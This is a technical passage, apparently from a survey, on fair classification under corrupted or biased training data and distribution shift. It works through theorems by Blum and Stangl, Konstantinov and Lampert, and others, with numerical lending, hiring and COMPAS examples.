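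The second test used COMPAS, with sex as the protected attribute, a target ratio of 0.9 and the wrong sex recorded for 3.5% of people. One adversary changed the recorded sex of people whom the best fair classifier rightly rejected, and the other changed it for people whom that classifier wrongly rejected. The researchers measured the results using the correct records.

| Method | Rightly rejected people moved | Wrongly rejected people moved |
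|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 67% accuracy, ratio 0.80 | 67% accuracy, ratio 0.80 |
| Error-tolerant | 60% accuracy, ratio 0.92 | 61% accuracy, ratio 0.91 |
| Hardt and colleagues' post-processing | 65% accuracy, ratio 0.87 | 58% accuracy, ratio 0.83 |

The error-tolerant method met the target both times but lost six or seven points of accuracy. Against the second adversary, a method by Lamy and colleagues that was designed for random errors was fairer, reaching a ratio of 0.97 with 57% accuracy. Post-processing aims at equalised odds, so selection rates are not the most appropriate test of it.

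The theorem doesn't explain this success. Women make up about a fifth of the defendants in COMPAS, so λ is at most 0.2, and the theorem guarantees nothing when 3.5% of the records are wrong. The two adversaries also followed fixed procedures, which the researchers say they didn't design to be the worst possible. A stronger adversary might do more damage.

### When whole records are corrupt

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, study an adversary with different powers. Chance selects a share α of the records, and the adversary may then replace everything in them, including features and labels. This adversary can't choose its targets but can do more to each one. (The error-tolerant method's guarantee also holds against an adversary that can do both.)

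They measure unfairness by the difference in selection rates, and prove that, for some model classes and populations, no method can avoid a certain amount of extra unfairness at least half the time. If P is the smaller group's share of the population, the extra difference is at least

α / (2P(1 − P)(1 − α))

up to a maximum of 1. With 1% of records corrupt, this is 2 percentage points when the groups are equal, 11 points when the smaller group makes up 5% of the population, and 51 points when it makes up 1%. More data doesn't help, because the adversary can make two different populations produce identical records. For equal opportunity, P is replaced by the share of people who are both in the group and truly positive, which is smaller still.

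The adversary can also cause unfairness without reducing accuracy, so a lender that monitored only accuracy would not notice. In another construction, the method returns the most accurate classifier available, but the gap in selection rates is at least α/(2P) wider than necessary. That is 10 percentage points when the group makes up 5% of the data and 1% is corrupted.

These proofs use model classes that contain very few classifiers. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) shows that allowing the lender to randomise removes some of the damage. The lender uses an ordinary group-aware classifier, but ignores its decisions for a random share of each group and approves those people with a fixed probability.

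For demographic parity, this limits the loss of accuracy to the order of α, which is the best possible even without a fairness constraint. Corrupting 1% of the records can shift the recorded selection rate of a group that makes up 5% of the records by up to 17 percentage points. But the lender can correct for this shift by changing 17% of the decisions in that group, which is less than 1% of all decisions.

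Calibration is about as robust as demographic parity, but other criteria are more fragile. Under equal opportunity, the loss of accuracy can be of order √α, so 1% corruption could reduce accuracy by about 10 percentage points, depending on the constants. Under equalised odds or predictive parity, an adversary can force a large loss even when α is tiny.

Blum and colleagues' result is more encouraging about accuracy than about fairness. They require the classifier to be fair on the corrupted records, so a small group's true selection rate may still differ from the recorded one by many percentage points. The result therefore doesn't remove the limits on true fairness that Konstantinov and Lampert found.

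All these limits assume that the lender has only one dataset and can't tell which records are wrong. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest having a trusted authority verify a small random subset. By checking 500 people from a group with a 20% error rate, the lender could estimate that rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. It could also compare the error rates of approved and refused applicants to see whether the errors were related to its decisions, and so whether the denoised constraints were safe to use.

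## Can a fairness constraint undo bias in the training data?

A fairness constraint can only rule classifiers out, so it can't improve accuracy on the records used for training. But if those records are biased, the classifier that fits them best may be a bad one, and ruling it out may improve accuracy on the true outcomes. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when this happens. Their approach requires people's groups to be recorded correctly. It leaves the labels as they are, whereas massaging changes them and Jiang and Nachum's method weights them.

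### Suitable women marked as unsuitable

Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who applied for a job. In each group 400 people are suitable, and their features identify them perfectly. Managers assessed the men correctly but marked a random 60% of the suitable women as unsuitable. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, marked suitable | 400 | 160 |
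| Suitable, marked unsuitable | 0 | 240 |
| Unsuitable, marked unsuitable | 600 | 600 |

A training program counts mistakes only against the managers' marks. By those marks, accepting the 400 suitable women makes 240 mistakes and rejecting them makes 160, so without a constraint the program rejects every woman.

Under equal opportunity, a classifier that accepts none of the 160 women marked suitable must also accept none of the 400 men marked suitable, so it makes 560 apparent mistakes. The perfect classifier accepts everyone marked suitable in both groups, so its true positive rate is 1 for both men and women, which satisfies the constraint. It makes only 240 apparent mistakes. The program therefore selects the perfect classifier, even without any information that the managers were biased.

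The perfect classifier violates equalised odds because it accepts 240 of the 840 women marked unsuitable, an apparent false positive rate of 29%, compared with zero for men. The classifier that satisfies equalised odds with the fewest apparent mistakes accepts all the suitable people in both groups, plus about 171 unsuitable men to make the false positive rates match.

### The recovery theorem

Blum and Stangl prove a more general result, which allows for noise and for missing people. Let r be the share of the population in group B, the group affected by bias. In each group, the Bayes-optimal classifier accepts the same share of people and is wrong about a random share η of them, with η below one half. Prevalence is therefore the same in both groups. The bias then changes group B's data in two steps:

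1. Each positive case stays in the data with probability β₊, and each negative case with probability β₋.
2. Each remaining positive case receives a negative label with probability ν.

In the employer's data, r is 0.5, η is 0, both β's are 1 and ν is 0.6. The theorem states that training under equal opportunity recovers the Bayes-optimal classifier for the true labels if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

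(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

The proof first shows that the Bayes-optimal classifier still satisfies the constraint. The bias removes or relabels positive cases at random, so the classifier's true positive rate in group B doesn't change. Next, Blum and Stangl take any other classifier that satisfies the constraint and remove mistakes in opposite directions until it is either too strict in both groups or too lenient in both. A classifier's apparent error changes linearly as it becomes stricter, and also as it becomes more lenient, so the lowest apparent error must come from the Bayes-optimal classifier, from rejecting everyone or from accepting everyone. Under the first inequality, the Bayes-optimal classifier has a lower apparent error than rejecting everyone, and under the second, it has a lower apparent error than accepting everyone.

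For the employer, the first inequality becomes 1 − 1.2r > 0, so women must make up less than five sixths of the applicants. With 1,000 women in the records, more than 200 men are enough. The accurately labelled group must be large enough that rejecting all its positive cases would substantially increase the error. If group B makes up at most a quarter of the population, the theorem holds for any amount of this bias as long as η is below one third.

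The theorem covers only a narrow kind of bias, because it assumes that relabelling is random among positive cases. If the 240 women whom the managers marked down were exactly the suitable women with engineering degrees, a classifier could reject all of them and still accept every woman marked suitable. Judged by the managers' labels, it would satisfy equal opportunity and make no mistakes, but it would repeat their bias in full.

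Relabelling must also go in only one direction. If the managers had also marked 40 unsuitable women as suitable, the perfect classifier would accept only 160 of the 200 women marked suitable. Its apparent true positive rate would be 80% for women and 100% for men, so the classifier would violate equal opportunity.

The assumption of equal prevalence matters when there is noise. A perfect classifier has a true positive rate of 1 in every group, whatever share of the group is suitable. But suppose the best classifier is wrong about 10% of people, and accepts 80% of men and 50% of women. Its true positive rates are then 97% and 90%, and the constraint excludes it because they are unequal. The employer can't check for equal prevalence in the biased records, so it needs other evidence, such as the surveys that showed the mismatch between drug use and drug arrests.

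### Missing people and wrong labels

If positive cases are missing from the training data but every label is correct, the harm depends on the noise rate η. Without noise, the people a good classifier should accept are all positive, and training can learn this from the few who remain. If η is one third, then among 300 women whom the best classifier would accept, 200 are suitable and 100 are not. When two thirds of the suitable women are missing, about 67 remain alongside the 100 unsuitable ones, and unconstrained training rejects the whole group.

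Equalised odds works as well as equal opportunity here, under the same conditions, because removing positive cases at random changes neither the share of positive cases that a classifier accepts nor its false positive rate.

Demographic parity fails in an example from Blum and Stangl, where half of each group is positive but half of group B's positive cases are missing from the training data. Out of every 100 people in group B, 25 positive and 50 negative cases remain. A perfect classifier accepts a third of these remaining cases and half of group A, so demographic parity rules it out.

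Demographic parity works on the employer's data, although Blum and Stangl say it is inadequate for relabelling too. The perfect classifier accepts 40% of the men and 40% of the women, and rejecting all the women would again require rejecting all the men. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) explain in *How to be fair?* that relabelling leaves everyone in the data, so a classifier's selection rates are the same in the biased records as in the population. When people are missing, which they call selection bias, even the correct classifier can have unequal selection rates in the data. Forcing those rates to be equal then overcorrects in favour of the group that the bias had harmed.

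An employer can avoid the overshoot by measuring selection rates on a representative set of applicants, and this set doesn't need labels. Favier and colleagues use this to explain earlier simulations by Wick and colleagues. In those simulations, models that minimised the disparity in the biased data got worse as selection bias increased, while one whose disparity was measured on unbiased, unlabelled data stayed fair and accurate.

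Reweighing, which gives group B's positive cases enough weight to match group A's positive rate, can undo either bias alone. For the employer, the weight is 3.5, so the 160 women marked suitable count as 560 and outweigh the 240 marked unsuitable. But Blum and Stangl show that the two biases together can make reweighing fail. Suppose a quarter of each group is positive, including 200 of the 800 people in group B. Two thirds of group B's negative cases go missing, which leaves 200, and half its positive cases get negative labels. Of the 400 people left, 100 have positive labels. That is still a quarter, so reweighing changes nothing. Because half of the 200 positive people have negative labels, accepting them all gives the same training error as rejecting them all.

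The table shows which methods can recover the best classifier, provided that prevalence is equal and the noise and group sizes are suitable.

| Method | Positive cases missing | Positive cases relabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Yes | No | No |
| Demographic parity on the biased data | No | Yes | No |
| Reweighing | Yes | Yes | Not always |

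The records can sometimes rule out an explanation. Favier and colleagues illustrate this with an invented dataset of 63 men and 37 women who have three levels of education.

| Share with a positive label | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's degree | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| Total | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

If men and women are equally suitable overall, random relabelling cannot be the only bias. Every man with a doctorate has a positive label and no man with only a bachelor's degree does, so men's labels cannot have been changed at random, and 71% of men must be suitable. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have positive labels, so relabelling can have affected at most a third of suitable women. At most 15 of the 37 women can then be suitable, which is 41%, compared with 71% of men.

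The data do fit another explanation, in which men and women with the same degree are equally suitable but a third of the suitable women have the wrong label. At each level of education, the women's positive rate is exactly two thirds of the men's. Real data would rarely be so clear, because the test requires precise rates for every combination of features.

### Extending the theorem

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, approach the problem through scores. If η(x) is the true probability that someone in group B with features x is positive, the biased data give

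(1 − ν)η(x) / [(1 − c)η(x) + c], where c = β₋/β₊

This formula changes the scores but keeps people in the same order. The most accurate classifier under equal opportunity sets a threshold for each group, so the bias can do harm only by misplacing the thresholds. If the noise η is the same for everyone, each true score is either η or 1 − η, and any threshold between the two gives the right decisions. In this setting, Sharma and Deshpande prove that Blum and Stangl's two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient.

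They then let the noise vary from person to person, up to a maximum below one half, and obtain the same sufficient conditions with the maximum in place of η. They assume that the best classifier accepts equal shares of the two groups and that prevalence is equal, and treat equal opportunity as a consequence, but it needs to be assumed separately. Suppose prevalence is 50% in both groups and the best classifier accepts half of each. If it misclassifies 20% of one group and 40% of the other, its true positive rates are 80% and 60%.

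Real scores also fall in the middle, where a misplaced threshold does change decisions. For arbitrary distributions, Sharma and Deshpande compare the trained classifier with one that can abstain, with a penalty of δ for each person it abstains on. The best such classifier abstains whenever the score is between δ and 1 − δ. If it satisfies equal opportunity on the people it decides about, and the two inequalities hold with δ in place of η, training on the biased data gives the same decisions for those people. With δ = 0.2, the guarantee excludes everyone who scores between 0.2 and 0.8, which for a lender may be most of the applicants who are hard to decide on.

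Another version of the theorem covers any model class whose most accurate classifier satisfies equal opportunity and remains the most accurate after small changes to the scores. The permitted size of those changes, ε, limits how much bias there can be for the theorem to hold. In the paper's illustration, ε is 0.05 and group B makes up 20% of the population. Large shares of the positive and negative cases can then be missing, but the two shares must be nearly equal. If no cases are missing, the theorem still holds when up to 25% of positive cases are relabelled.

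Sharma and Deshpande also extend the results from equal opportunity to demographic parity. For relabelling without noise, their condition gives the same limit of five sixths for the employer. But it implies that demographic parity can recover from any number of missing positive cases, which contradicts Blum and Stangl's example. The two results agree only if selection rates refer to the original population rather than the biased sample.

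Bias can also accumulate, which Sharma and Deshpande study by applying bias repeatedly. Suppose women make up 40% of applicants, η is 20%, and each year managers change the labels of a fifth of the suitable women who still have positive labels to negative. Under Blum and Stangl's conditions, equal opportunity can recover the best classifier for 12 years. In the thirteenth, rejecting everyone gives the lowest apparent error.

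### When the mix of groups changes

In all these examples, the aim is to do well on a population that differs from the training data. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, study the case where only the groups' shares of the population differ between training and use, and each classifier has the same error rate within a group in both.

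They start with a constraint that requires equal error rates across groups. Suppose an unconstrained classifier is wrong about 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, and the best classifier under the constraint is wrong about 18% of each. Whether the constraint improves overall accuracy depends on the majority's share of the population where the classifier will be used. The break-even share is

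(0.30 − 0.18) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 60%

If the majority makes up 90% of that population, the constraint raises the overall error from 12% to 18%. If it makes up half, the constraint lowers the error from 20% to 18%. A constraint is therefore most likely to improve overall accuracy when the training data greatly under-represent the minority. The minority benefits from the constraint in both cases, even though overall accuracy falls in the first.

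Maity and colleagues also show when a constraint achieves full recovery. A classifier's overall error is the average of its error rates for each combination of group and label, weighted by the share of people in each combination. Equalised odds requires the error rate among positive cases to be the same in both groups, and likewise among negative cases. Replacing positive cases from one group with positive cases from the other therefore does not change the overall error. If the training data differ from the data in use only by such replacements, each fair classifier has the same overall error in both, so the fair classifier with the lowest error in training also has the lowest error in use.

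This works however badly the training data represent the groups, as long as the overall shares of positive and negative labels stay the same. But the most accurate classifier for the target population must satisfy equalised odds, which has to be assumed because the constraint can't establish it. The target population also can't differ from the training data within groups, so a bank gets no guarantee if its new applicants have different finances from its old ones.

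Removing positive cases from one group, as Blum and Stangl do, breaks the rule about labels because it lowers the overall share of positives. Maity and colleagues prove a necessary and sufficient condition for a fairness constraint to undo bias, and it covers such changes too. They split the bias into a part that the constraint cancels, whatever its size, and a remainder that must be small enough not to change which classifier is best. If the remainder is too large, enforcing fairness can reduce accuracy on the target population even when the best classifier for that population is fair.

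They tested the result on COMPAS with four groups defined by sex and race. They trained on the original mix of defendants and tested on a sample with equal numbers from each group and the original share of reoffenders. Over 100 random splits, a classifier trained under equalised odds classified 65.2% of this sample correctly, compared with 63.4% for one with only a loose constraint. On the original mix, the equalised-odds classifier was less accurate, at 66.0% compared with 66.8%. Both differences are small and depend on recorded reoffending, so the test doesn't show whether the constraint helps when the labels are biased.

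### Tests with injected bias

Researchers can test recovery more directly by starting with data they treat as correct and adding bias to the training set. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) did this with simulated people in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*. Group B made up 20% of the population, and η was 40%. The researchers removed varying shares of group B's positive cases, trained a logistic regression with seven parameters under equalised odds, and measured how often its decisions matched those of the Bayes-optimal classifier.

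| Training examples | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

The theorem assumes unlimited data, and even this simple model needed about 30,000 examples to come close to the result it guarantees. With 300 examples and 90% of group B's positive cases missing, the model agreed with the best classifier on only about 64% of group B. With 3,000 examples, an unconstrained model did better when no more than 20% of those cases were missing. An employer with a few thousand mildly biased records could therefore lose accuracy by adding the constraint, even if the theorem's other assumptions held. Adjusting thresholds after training gave similar results.

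The researchers then broke the assumptions one at a time, using 30,000 training examples. When the best classifier accepted 80% of group A and 50% of group B, the model's agreement with it on group B fell to 42.3%, worse than a coin toss. Agreement also fell when the two groups had different amounts of label noise. With 40% noise in one group and 20% in the other, for example, the best classifier has true positive rates of 60% and 80% on the training data, so equalised odds excludes it. This is consistent with Blum and Stangl, who had already shown that equalised odds can't handle relabelling. Unequal noise is also a problem for equal opportunity, which would have excluded the best classifier here too.

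Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, ran a broader test on Adult, German credit, COMPAS, a bank marketing dataset and simulated data. They combined ten levels of missing positive cases with ten levels of missing negative cases, and separately relabelled 0% to 90% of the disadvantaged group's positive cases. They trained nine fairness methods on each version and tested them on unaltered data.

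Many of the methods became much less accurate and less fair as the bias increased, and ordinary logistic regression was often fairer. Three methods stayed stable: reweighing, Jiang and Nachum's weights, and the randomised version of the reductions approach. The version that picks a single classifier from a grid was very unstable, so randomisation may help when data are biased.

In Favier and colleagues' own experiments on simulated data, reweighing coped worse with selection bias than their theory predicted, possibly because they used it with a random forest. Stability in Sharma and colleagues' tests means only that added bias changed the results little. The COMPAS test labels, for example, still record rearrests, so a method can be stable on them and reproduce whatever bias they already contained.

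Sharma and colleagues prove a bound for reweighing when either positive or negative cases are missing from one group. With enough data, reweighing's expected loss on the original population is at most 16/α³ times the lowest achievable loss, plus a small sampling error. α is the size of the smallest combination of group and label divided by the size of the largest. For the employer's applicants, α is 400/600, so the factor is 54. If the best possible classifier misjudged 2% of applicants, the bound would allow reweighing to misjudge all of them.

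## Which guarantees survive a change in the population?

Even a classifier trained on accurate records may be used on a population that differs from its training data, for example after a bank opens branches in another region, a disease spreads, or a recession changes who applies for loans. Researchers call this change in the joint distribution of features, group and label "distribution shift". A fairness guarantee may hold under one kind of shift and fail under another, so the kinds need separate names.

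### Five kinds of shift

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of features | The chance of a positive label for people with given features and group | Applicants' incomes fall, but people with a given income repay as often as before |
| Label shift | The overall share of positive labels | The mix of features and groups among people with each label | A disease is more common in a new region, but affects the same kinds of people in the same way |
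| Concept shift | The chance of a positive label for people with given features | The distribution of features | A new drug prevents complications in patients whose records look the same as before |
| Demographic shift | The groups' shares of the population | Features and labels within each group | Women's share of applicants rises from 30% to 50% |
| Group-conditional prevalence shift | Prevalence within groups, often by different amounts | The features of people with each label in each group | Pollution makes a disease more common in one group, but its symptoms stay the same |

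Researchers don't use these names consistently. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) defines covariate shift as a change in the features, without requiring anything else to stay fixed. Asiaee and Aryan call the last kind group-conditional prior probability shift, while Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) call it label shift in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*. Several kinds can also occur together. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) call these combinations compound shifts in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, and say that most real shifts are of this type.

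### Theorem 3.4 in a new population

Theorem 3.4 of Celis and colleagues limits the damage when the estimated distribution D̂ differs from the true distribution D. Their proof only compares two distributions, and no step uses the fact that the training sample came from D. The distribution that the classifier meets in use, D′, can therefore take D's place. (This is an inference from the proof. Celis and colleagues don't state it.) For the classifier that the algorithm chose on the old data, the theorem then gives:

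error under D′ ≤ error of f* under D′ + 2 d_TV(D̂, D′)

lowest rate under D′ ≥ τ × highest rate under D′ − ε − κ′

Here κ′ is twice the largest difference between any group's rate under D̂ and its rate under D′, over all classifiers in the model class. The classifier f* is now the most accurate one for the new population that satisfies the tau-rule with a margin of κ′. The gap between D̂ and D′ comes partly from errors in estimating the old population and partly from the change to the new one. A larger sample reduces only the estimation error.

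For a small group, a population shift weakens the guarantee as fast as an estimation error does. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 applicants belong to group B, and the lender approves 50 of those 100. The next year, group B applicants with lower incomes replace 20 of the 50, and the same classifier refuses them. Only 2% of all applicants have changed, but group B's selection rate has fallen from 50% to 30%.

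κ′ is then at least 0.4, well above the limit of 0.2 for τ = 0.8, so there is no f* and the accuracy guarantee disappears. If the highest selection rate is 50%, the fairness guarantee disappears too, because 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 is already zero without subtracting ε.

If group sizes stay the same, moving a share d of the population can change a rate by up to d divided by the share of people on whom the rate is based. True positive rates can therefore change more than selection rates, because they are based on fewer people. If group B is 10% of the population and half of its members repay, moving 2% of the population could change the group's true positive rate by 40 points.

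### When only the groups' shares change

Total variation distance can also overstate the danger. Suppose group B grows from 10% to 40% of applicants and nothing changes within either group. The distance between the old and new populations is 0.3, so the accuracy guarantee loosens by 60 percentage points. But each group's selection rate, error rates and PPV stay the same, so the shift adds nothing to κ′, and any criterion that compares these two groups still holds.

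*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines fairness by what happens when the groups' shares of the population change. In the paper's example, a model selects 80% of one group and 40% of the other. If the second group makes up a share π of the population, the overall selection rate is 0.8 − 0.4π. It falls from 80% to 40% as π goes from 0 to 1, and this 40-point range equals the gap between the groups' selection rates. A classifier satisfies demographic parity exactly when its overall selection rate doesn't depend on π. It satisfies equal opportunity exactly when its overall true positive rate doesn't depend on the second group's share of the truly positive people.

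Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) seem to disagree. In *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, they warn that earlier fairness assurances often become invalid when some subgroups grow or shrink. Both claims can be right, because the subgroups that grow may cut across the groups being compared. Suppose a lender approves 60% of younger men, 40% of older men, 40% of younger women and 60% of older women. If half of each sex is older, it approves 50% of men and 50% of women. If older people come to make up 80% of each sex, it approves 44% of men and 56% of women, a ratio of 0.79.

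### When prevalence changes in one group

Asiaee and Aryan prove that equalised odds carries over exactly under group-conditional prevalence shift. A classifier decides from a person's features and perhaps their group, so if repayers in group B have the same mix of features as before, it approves the same share of them, however many there are. The same is true of defaulters. Each group's TPR and FPR therefore stay the same at any threshold, and a classifier that violated equalised odds in training will violate it by the same amount in use.

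Selection rates behave differently because they combine positive and negative people, and so depend on the group's prevalence p, as in the first lending example:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, where prevalence is 30%. Prevalence then rises to 50% in group B. The table shows the effect on 1,000 members of that group.

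| Group B | Prevalence 30% | Prevalence 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and selected | 240 of 300 | 400 of 500 |
| Negative and selected | 140 of 700 | 100 of 500 |
| Selection rate | 38% | 50% |
| PPV | 240/380 = 63% | 400/500 = 80% |

Group A's selection rate is still 38%, so the ratio of selection rates falls from 1 to 0.76 and the classifier fails the 80% rule. The ratio of PPVs falls from 1 to 0.79. The classifier is unchanged and still satisfies equalised odds.

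Could a better-designed classifier keep demographic parity at both prevalences? Asiaee and Aryan's impossibility theorem rules this out apart from special cases. Write the selection rates for both groups before and after the shift, require them to be equal each time, and subtract one equation from the other. The result is:

change in p_A × (TPR_A − FPR_A) = change in p_B × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

The theorem lists two exceptions. Either the classifier is uninformative in every group, with TPR equal to FPR, or the changes in prevalence exactly offset the differences between TPR and FPR. In the example, TPR − FPR is 0.6 in both groups, so parity survives only if both prevalences change by the same number of percentage points. By the equation, parity also survives if prevalence changes only in a group where the classifier is uninformative, a case the theorem omits. Elsewhere, Asiaee and Aryan suggest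 that changing both prevalences by the same proportion is enough. For an informative classifier that starts with demographic parity, this preserves parity only if the groups also have the same FPR.

They prove a similar theorem for predictive parity, but leave one of its exceptions as an unspecified "nonlinear constraint". Rearranging Chouldechova's identity makes it clearer:

PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR

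If a classifier has some true and false positives in each group, predictive parity survives only when p/(1 − p), the odds of a positive label, changes by the same factor in both groups. Label shift as defined in the first table has this effect, so predictive parity survives it. The theorem's other exception, equal values of TPR/FPR, isn't enough to preserve predictive parity, which fails in the example even though TPR/FPR is 4 in both groups.

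PPV is especially sensitive to prevalence when positive cases are rare. With the same TPR and FPR, suppose prevalence is 2% in both groups and then rises to 5% in one. That group's selection rate rises from 21% to 23%, which easily passes the 80% rule. But its PPV rises from 8% to 17%, so the ratio between the groups' PPVs is 0.43.

Asiaee and Aryan's simulations closely match the formulas. As prevalence changed, their measure of the equalised odds gap stayed at about 0.03, while the gap in selection rates ranged from almost zero to over 20 points. Asiaee and Aryan also resampled the Adult data to create prevalence shifts. For a model trained on the original data, the gap in selection rates was 14.9 points at prevalences of 20% and 25%, and 21.6 points at 8% and 45%. They built every shift to fit their assumption, so the results confirm the algebra but don't show how often real shifts fit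 it.

A classifier can also keep satisfying equalised odds after a shift while its decisions get worse. When prevalence in group B rises from 30% to 50%, the odds of repayment at every score in that group rise by a factor of 7/3, so a person who scored 0.3 now has a 50% chance of repaying. A lender that keeps its threshold at 0.5 will refuse people who scored 0.4, although they are now more likely than not to repay. A method that adapts to the shift by lowering group B's threshold to 0.3 would correct this, but it would raise the group's TPR and FPR and so break equalised odds.

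### When the features change instead

Different kinds of shift can cause the same change in prevalence. Suppose half of group B scores 0.8 and half scores 0.2, and the lender approves those who score 0.8. Prevalence is 50%, and the TPR and FPR are again 80% and 20%. Prevalence then falls to 35%, either because only a quarter of the group now scores 0.8 (covariate shift), or because people with any given set of features have become less likely to repay, in the way that a prevalence shift requires.

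| Group B | Before | After covariate shift | After prevalence shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50% | 35% | 35% |
| TPR | 80% | 57% | 80% |
| FPR | 20% | 8% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 25% | 41% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% | 68% |

Under covariate shift, the scores remain correct but the error rates change. More repayers now come from the half of the scale that the lender refuses, so the TPR falls. *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2020) gives equal opportunity as an example of a criterion that methods relying only on the original labels may fail to protect. The lender's PPV stays at 80% only because everyone it approves has the same score. If approved applicants had a range of scores, a change in the mix of those scores would change the PPV too.

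*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives general conditions for two of the criteria. The gap in selection rates stays the same if the distribution of features within each group does. The equalised odds gap stays the same if the distribution of features among people with the same group and label does. Demographic parity therefore survives a concept shift that leaves the distribution of features within each group unchanged, because the classifier makes the same decisions as before. Those decisions may be much worse, since the relationship between features and labels has changed.

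The table combines these conditions with the results above. It shows whether an informative classifier that satisfies a criterion exactly is guaranteed to keep satisfying it. The last column covers scores that equal each person's true chance of a positive label, given their features and group.

| Shift | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Predictive parity | Calibration of true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
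| Covariate shift | No | No | No | Yes |
| Label shift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Concept shift | Yes | No | No | No |
| Demographic shift, in the groups compared | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group-conditional prevalence shift | No | Yes | No | No |

### When equalised odds stops carrying over

The result for equalised odds assumes that the features of people with the same label stay the same. This is implausible when the label divides a continuous scale in two. With loans, for example, some people repay comfortably and others only just manage, while some defaulters miss by a little and others by a lot. Suppose wages rise in group B and many of its members move up one step on this scale.

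| 1,000 members of group B | Share approved | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repay comfortably | 90% | 150 | 300 |
| Only just repay | 70% | 150 | 200 |
| Only just default | 50% | 200 | 250 |
| Default by a lot | 8% | 500 | 250 |

Prevalence rises from 30% to 50%, as in the earlier example, but this time the TPR also rises from 80% to 82% and the FPR from 20% to 29%, because more of the remaining defaulters look like repayers. If nothing changes in group A, its FPR is still 20% and equalised odds fails. The selection rate rises to 55.5%, more than the formula predicts from the change in prevalence alone.

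Doctors know this as the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016) that people close to the cut-off for a disease are the most likely to get a wrong test result, so a test's error rates depend on how many such people there are. In their simulations, a disease affected 20% of people in each of two populations with different distributions of the underlying trait. The test detected 85% of cases in one population and 98% in the other, with false positive rates of 5% and 1% respectively.

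Real tests sometimes show this effect too. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a significant association between prevalence and a test's error rates. In the pooled results, the FPR rose by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence. At that rate, a 20-point rise in one group's prevalence would raise its FPR by 2 to 10 points. Equalised odds may therefore hold approximately after a small shift in prevalence, but it would be unwise to rely on it holding exactly.

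Biased labels cause a different problem, because they can distort the measured false positive rate (FPR). Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in a group reoffend, and a risk tool flags 80% of them and 20% of the other 600. Police arrest a random half of the reoffenders and nobody else. The records then count the 200 reoffenders who weren't arrested as negatives, and the tool flagged 160 of them. It also flagged 120 people who didn't reoffend, so the recorded FPR is (160 + 120)/800, or 35%, while the true FPR is 20%.

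| | True prevalence | True FPR | Recorded TPR | Recorded FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police arrest half of reoffenders | 40% | 20% | 80% | 35% |
| Police arrest three quarters | 40% | 20% | 80% | 29% |
| More people reoffend, police arrest half | 60% | 20% | 80% | 46% |

In the second row, only the behaviour of the police has changed. Schrouff and colleagues call a change in how people assign labels "annotation shift", to distinguish it from a real change in prevalence. In the third row, the true labels fit the assumption of prevalence shift perfectly, but the recorded labels don't. If either change affected only one group, equalised odds would no longer hold on the recorded labels. Equal opportunity would still hold because the arrests are random among reoffenders, the same condition that makes it work in Blum and Stangl's recovery theorem. If police concentrated on certain neighbourhoods,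 the recorded TPR could change as well.

*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that introducing a classifier can also change the labels, causing concept shift even when the features stay the same. Suppose a hospital flags 80 of the 100 patients in each group who would otherwise become seriously ill. Extra care prevents the illness in half of the flagged patients in group A and a quarter of those in group B. In group A, 40 flagged and 20 unflagged patients become ill, so the TPR is 67%. In group B, 60 flagged and 20 unflagged patients become ill, so the TPR is 75%. The predictions now appear less accurate for group A because it benefited more from the extra care.

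### How far can fairness drift?

A lender may not know how its applicants will change, but may be willing to assume a limit on how much. Chen and colleagues calculate how unfair a finished classifier could become within such a limit. For group-conditional prevalence shift and two groups, let b_A and b_B be the largest possible changes in prevalence. Then:

new gap in selection rates ≤ old gap + b_A |TPR_A − FPR_A| + b_B |TPR_B − FPR_B|

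In the earlier example, group A's prevalence didn't change and group B's rose by 0.2. The bound is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 points, which equals the gap between 38% and 50%. If each group's prevalence could change by 0.2, the bound would be 24 points, but the gap could reach that only if the two prevalences moved in opposite directions.

This is much more precise than Theorem 3.4 because it uses the error rates of one classifier, while κ′ has to allow for every classifier in the model class. If the features can separate repayers from defaulters perfectly, a 20-point change in prevalence makes κ′ at least 0.4, even if the lender's classifier changes by only 12 points.

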